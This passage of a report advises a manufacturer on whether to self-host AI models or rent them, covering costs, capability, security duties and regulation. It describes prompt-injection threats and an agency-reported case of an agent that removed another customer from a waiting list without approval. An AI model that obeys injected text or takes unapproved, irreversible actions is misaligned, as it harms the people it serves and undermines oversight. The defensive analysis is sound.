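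Six factors matter, roughly in this order:

1. Harm if the prompts leak. A bracket price is useful to a rival for a few weeks, while a thief can use a leaked password at once.
2. Harm if the service stops or refuses. Some jobs can wait a week, and others come up only in an emergency.
3. The capability the job needs. Self-hosting usually means using an open-weight model, and the strongest models are closed.
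4. The hostile text the agent must read. The more there is, the stronger the case for the model that is hardest to hijack, which for now is probably a closed one.
5. Staff who can patch and monitor a server, including during holidays.
6. Cost.

Exposure is the first factor to consider because a company can't take back a leaked prompt. Cost comes last because a company should use it only to choose between arrangements that are already safe enough. Staffing can outweigh the first two factors, since prompts may be less safe on a neglected in-house server than they were with a provider.

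### What self-hosting costs in capability

CAISI's 2026 estimates put two leading open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, about seven or eight months behind the best closed ones. Both need a lot of hardware. A 27-billion-parameter model that suits the manufacturer's budget is probably further behind, and CAISI's estimates don't cover it. The gap also grows if a company keeps the same model while the best models keep improving. A model that was eight months behind when the company installed it would then be 20 months behind a year later.

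This may not matter for routine work. In Chen and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-27B completed more ordinary office tasks than GPT-5 and nearly as many as Gemini 3 Pro. These scores are fairly good evidence that a small open-weight model can handle simple office tasks. They don't show that the three models are equally capable, because AgentDojo may be too easy to separate strong models.

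The manufacturer can measure the gap on its own work. It could have both models extract the price, quantity and delivery time from 200 old bids, then count the errors against what staff have already recorded. If both get nearly everything right, the frontier model's extra capability is worth little for this job.

### When does self-hosting pay for itself?

A provider charges for each token, while a company's own server costs about the same each month however much the company uses it. The two cost the same at the break-even point:

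*break-even tokens per month = fixed monthly hosting cost ÷ provider's price per token*

Prices change often, so this example uses assumed figures. Suppose a server costs the manufacturer $2,000 a month, including electricity and a share of the purchase price, and a provider charges an average of $2 per million tokens. The break-even point is then 2,000 ÷ 0.000002, or one billion tokens a month.

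The purchasing agent uses far less than that. It reads about 1,733 messages a month. If each message took 28,000 tokens, the average Xu and colleagues measured for an undefended agent's task, the agent would use about 49 million tokens a month and the provider would charge about $97. The server would be cheaper only if the provider charged more than about $41 per million tokens. The manufacturer should redo the calculation with current prices, but my assumptions would have to be wrong by a factor of about 20 to reverse the result.

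Staff time makes self-hosting harder to justify. If patching and monitoring take $4,000 of an engineer's time each month, the fixed cost triples, and so does the break-even volume. The server must also be fast enough to process that volume. A billion tokens a month is about 390 per second, running continuously.

Several workloads can share one server, so a company should add up their tokens before using the formula. It should also use a provider's price for the same open-weight model or one about as capable, because part of a frontier model's price pays for capability that the self-hosted model doesn't have.

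### Who does the security work?

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, divides most security duties between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy and maintain it. One company can be both. The table applies this division to the two ways of running a model, although contracts with providers vary.

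| Work | With a provider | With self-hosting |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The provider patches the inference server, and the organisation patches its harness and tools | The organisation patches all of it, and depends on the model's developer for better weights |
| Guard models | The provider may run some, and the organisation adds its own | The organisation installs and tunes them all |
| Abuse monitoring | The provider watches for attacks across its customers, and the organisation watches its agent's tool calls | The organisation does all of it and sees only attacks on itself |
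| Logs | The organisation logs prompts and tool calls, but may not be able to see the provider's server logs | The organisation keeps and protects every log |
| Testing | The provider tests the model, and the organisation tests the whole agent | The organisation tests the model as installed and the whole agent |
| Incident response | The provider handles break-ins on its servers, and the organisation contains its own agent | The organisation does both |

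Renting a model leaves the organisation with much of this work. Under ETSI's standard, a system operator must log what the system and its users do, test the system before deployment, and maintain an incident plan, whoever runs the model. The operator must also check any outside provider it works with.

Self-hosting adds duties that are easy to overlook. An organisation must rerun evaluations on a released model it intends to use, rather than rely only on the developer's published scores. If it picks a model that is poorly documented or poorly secured, it has to justify that choice in writing, assess the risk and add other safeguards. ETSI requires developers to supply security updates "where possible", but says some of its requirements for developers apply less to open-source models. A company that finds a weakness in a downloaded model may therefore have nobody to ask for a fix.

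Training the model further creates more work. A company that builds its own agent around a rented model already seems to count as a developer of the system under ETSI's broad definition. If it also trains a downloaded model to resist injection, it becomes responsible for the adapted model. It must then keep a separate environment for that training and should document where the training data came from. A company that chooses self-hosting to retrain the model should include this work in its costs.

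### What binds whom?

Most official advice on agent security is voluntary. The main government guidance is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK wrote. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency and one of the six, announced it on 1 May. In the US, NIST is working on standards for agents. OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, publishes separate lists of the main risks for language-model applications and for agents. The EU AI Act, however, is law, and the European Union amended it in July 2026.

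| Source | Whom it addresses | Force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on agents | Governments, critical infrastructure and industry | Advice |
| NIST's work on agents | Developers and users of agents | Consultation and voluntary standards work |
| ETSI's baseline | Developers, system operators and those who control the data | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires it |
| OWASP's lists | Anyone who builds or tests these systems | Voluntary |
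| AI Act, staff knowledge of AI | Organisations that supply or use AI systems | Binding |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The models' developers | Binding |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly those who supply the systems, with some duties for users | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive process needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the process may be less risky.

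One of their scenarios closely resembles the original purchasing agent. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only when the agent starts work. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every step. Moving the model to the company's own server would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker came in through a tool.

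The agencies recommend several controls that work under any hosting arrangement. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete logs. The organisation should increase an agent's autonomy in stages and be able to return to an earlier version that behaved well. The agencies say their guidance is general and should not be treated as legal advice.

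NIST's work is less advanced. CADE's *US standards body seeks input on securing AI agent systems* reports that on 12 January 2026 CAISI asked industry and researchers for their views. The law firm Pillsbury thinks NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative may lead to guidance that affects what buyers demand from vendors, and possibly what regulators expect in some sectors. Voluntary standards could then eventually have some practical force.

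National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Estonia's catalogue entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists no related directive or regulation, which suggests that a company can't show that it complies with the AI Act just by following the standard.

The six agencies recommend OWASP's work as a starting point for identifying how someone might attack an agent. They also warn that OWASP's 2025 list focuses on weaknesses in language models, so it may miss attacks that only affect agents. A company that uses the list as a checklist could overlook an attack that goes through its own tools.

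### The AI Act's cybersecurity duties

The AI Act's main cybersecurity requirements, in Article 15, apply only to high-risk systems. These systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change what they do by exploiting their weaknesses, which seems to cover prompt injection. The July amendment moved the requirements' start date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The National Law Review's examples of Annex III uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

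The purchasing agent is probably not high-risk, because comparing bids for brackets is not among those examples, but an agent that scores job applicants probably is high-risk. The injected CV in David C's example could therefore become a legal problem for the recruiter from December 2027, whether it rents or hosts the model.

The amendment also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date from the rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

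"Provider" means something different in the Act than in this report. It covers a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, so an employer that builds its own recruitment agent could be a provider. Such a company needs a written agreement with its model's supplier, covering the information and technical help the company needs to comply. The amendment exempts suppliers of free and open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. An employer that downloads an open-weight model for a high-risk system may still need an agreement with the model's developer, which could be hard to get.

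Some duties already apply. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says that the amendment did not delay the obligations on developers of general-purpose models. Companies that use AI in the EU must also take measures to help their staff understand it, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. If the manufacturer operates in the EU, this duty covers the buyers who use the purchasing agent.

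### Three workloads, three decisions

The manufacturer now has three jobs for models. The rebuilt purchasing agent reads bids. A web-research agent answers staff questions about markets and suppliers from public web pages. A third model stays in reserve for the security team to use when investigating a break-in.

| Factor | Purchasing agent | Web-research agent | Incident-response model |
|---|---|---|---|
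| Harm if prompts leak | Moderate, since they contain current bids | Low, if staff keep secrets out of their questions | Severe, since logs may contain passwords |
| Harm if the service stops or refuses | Low, since buyers can read bids for a few days | Low, since staff can search for themselves | Severe, since the attack may be continuing |
| Capability needed | Low | High | Moderate to high |
| Hostile text | Some bids | Any page it opens | Much of the log |
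| Staff needed for self-hosting | More than a small IT department can easily spare | The same | Security staff who rehearse with it |
| Monthly use | About 49 million tokens | Depends on staff demand | Almost none until an incident |

The purchasing agent should use a large provider under a direct contract that forbids storing prompts. The provider could still break that promise, and the company would lose some bargaining power if the bids leaked. But the work is simple, the volume is far below the break-even point, and a hijacked model can only falsify three numbers per bid. The decision would change if the bids concerned defence work, or if the company already ran a well-maintained model server for something else, because adding 49 million tokens a month to it would cost very little.

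This agent is hard to fit within the agencies' limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks because bids are confidential. The manufacturer can reasonably call the rebuilt version low-risk, since a buyer approves every order and the model can't search contracts. The original agent would be harder to defend as low-risk because it could send any text to any address.

The web-research agent should run on a hosted frontier model, preferably through a browser agent with the provider's safeguards switched on. It needs to be both capable and resistant to injection, because it answers open-ended questions and reads more hostile text than the other two agents. It should have no access to internal systems, because any page request can send data out. Staff should keep confidential plans out of their questions, since a hijacked agent could leak a question by including it in a web address it requests.

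It should also only read pages, without logging in or filling in forms. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it. The agency didn't attribute the incident to an injection, so a model that resisted every injection could still have made the same mistake.

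The company should host an open-weight model itself for incident response, because commercial providers' filters can block investigators. This happened to Hugging Face, whose investigators did the work with an open-weight model on its own machines instead. The break-even formula is little help here because the model may process almost nothing for months, and the company is paying to have it available in an emergency.

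Keeping the model in reserve involves more than storing its weights on a disk. The security team should:

- run the model on a machine that doesn't share passwords or a network with the systems it may have to investigate
- record the hash of the weights and keep a copy that an intruder can't reach
- update the inference server and rehearse with old logs every few months, checking that the model doesn't refuse
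- give the model no tools, so that hostile text in a log can mislead the investigators but can't trigger an action.

Rehearsals would also show whether a smaller model is good enough. If it isn't, the company could arrange to rent a larger machine during an incident. That would be cheaper than owning one, but a machine might not be available that day, and the cloud company's administrators might be able to see the logs.

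If the team later gives the model tools, the model will become an agent and need tighter controls. In its July advice on agents in cyber defence, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) mentions live monitoring, alerts, logs of every action and a way to halt the agent. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* adds that agents should be isolated and gain autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

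### A mixed arrangement and its weak point

The manufacturer therefore runs two workloads at a provider and one on its own machine. Some companies go further and split the requests from a single agent. A gateway sends confidential prompts to a self-hosted model and everything else to a provider, so the company can use a frontier model for most of its work while keeping confidential data in-house.

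The weakness is the rule that sorts the prompts. A single mistake sends a secret to the wrong place, and the answer may still look normal. Novita's routing error lasted more than five months, even though Novita was a specialist host. Letting a language model decide which prompts are confidential is particularly risky, because planted text may be able to influence the decision. So is having the gateway switch to the provider whenever the in-house server fails, because an ordinary outage can then expose every confidential prompt.

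The manufacturer can avoid both by using ordinary code to sort data by its source. Anything from the contract store would go to the in-house model, whatever its text says, and would wait if that model were down. The company could also plant secrets in test prompts, as Moore did, to check that nothing confidential reaches the provider.

Sorting by source still fails if text gets separated from the record of its origin. Suppose a buyer pastes a contract clause into a question for the web-research agent. The gateway classifies the whole message as a staff question and sends the clause to the provider. A mixed arrangement also gives the company the duties in both columns of the duties table, since it has to check a provider and run a server. That extra work may be a good reason for a small IT department to keep only the reserve model in-house.
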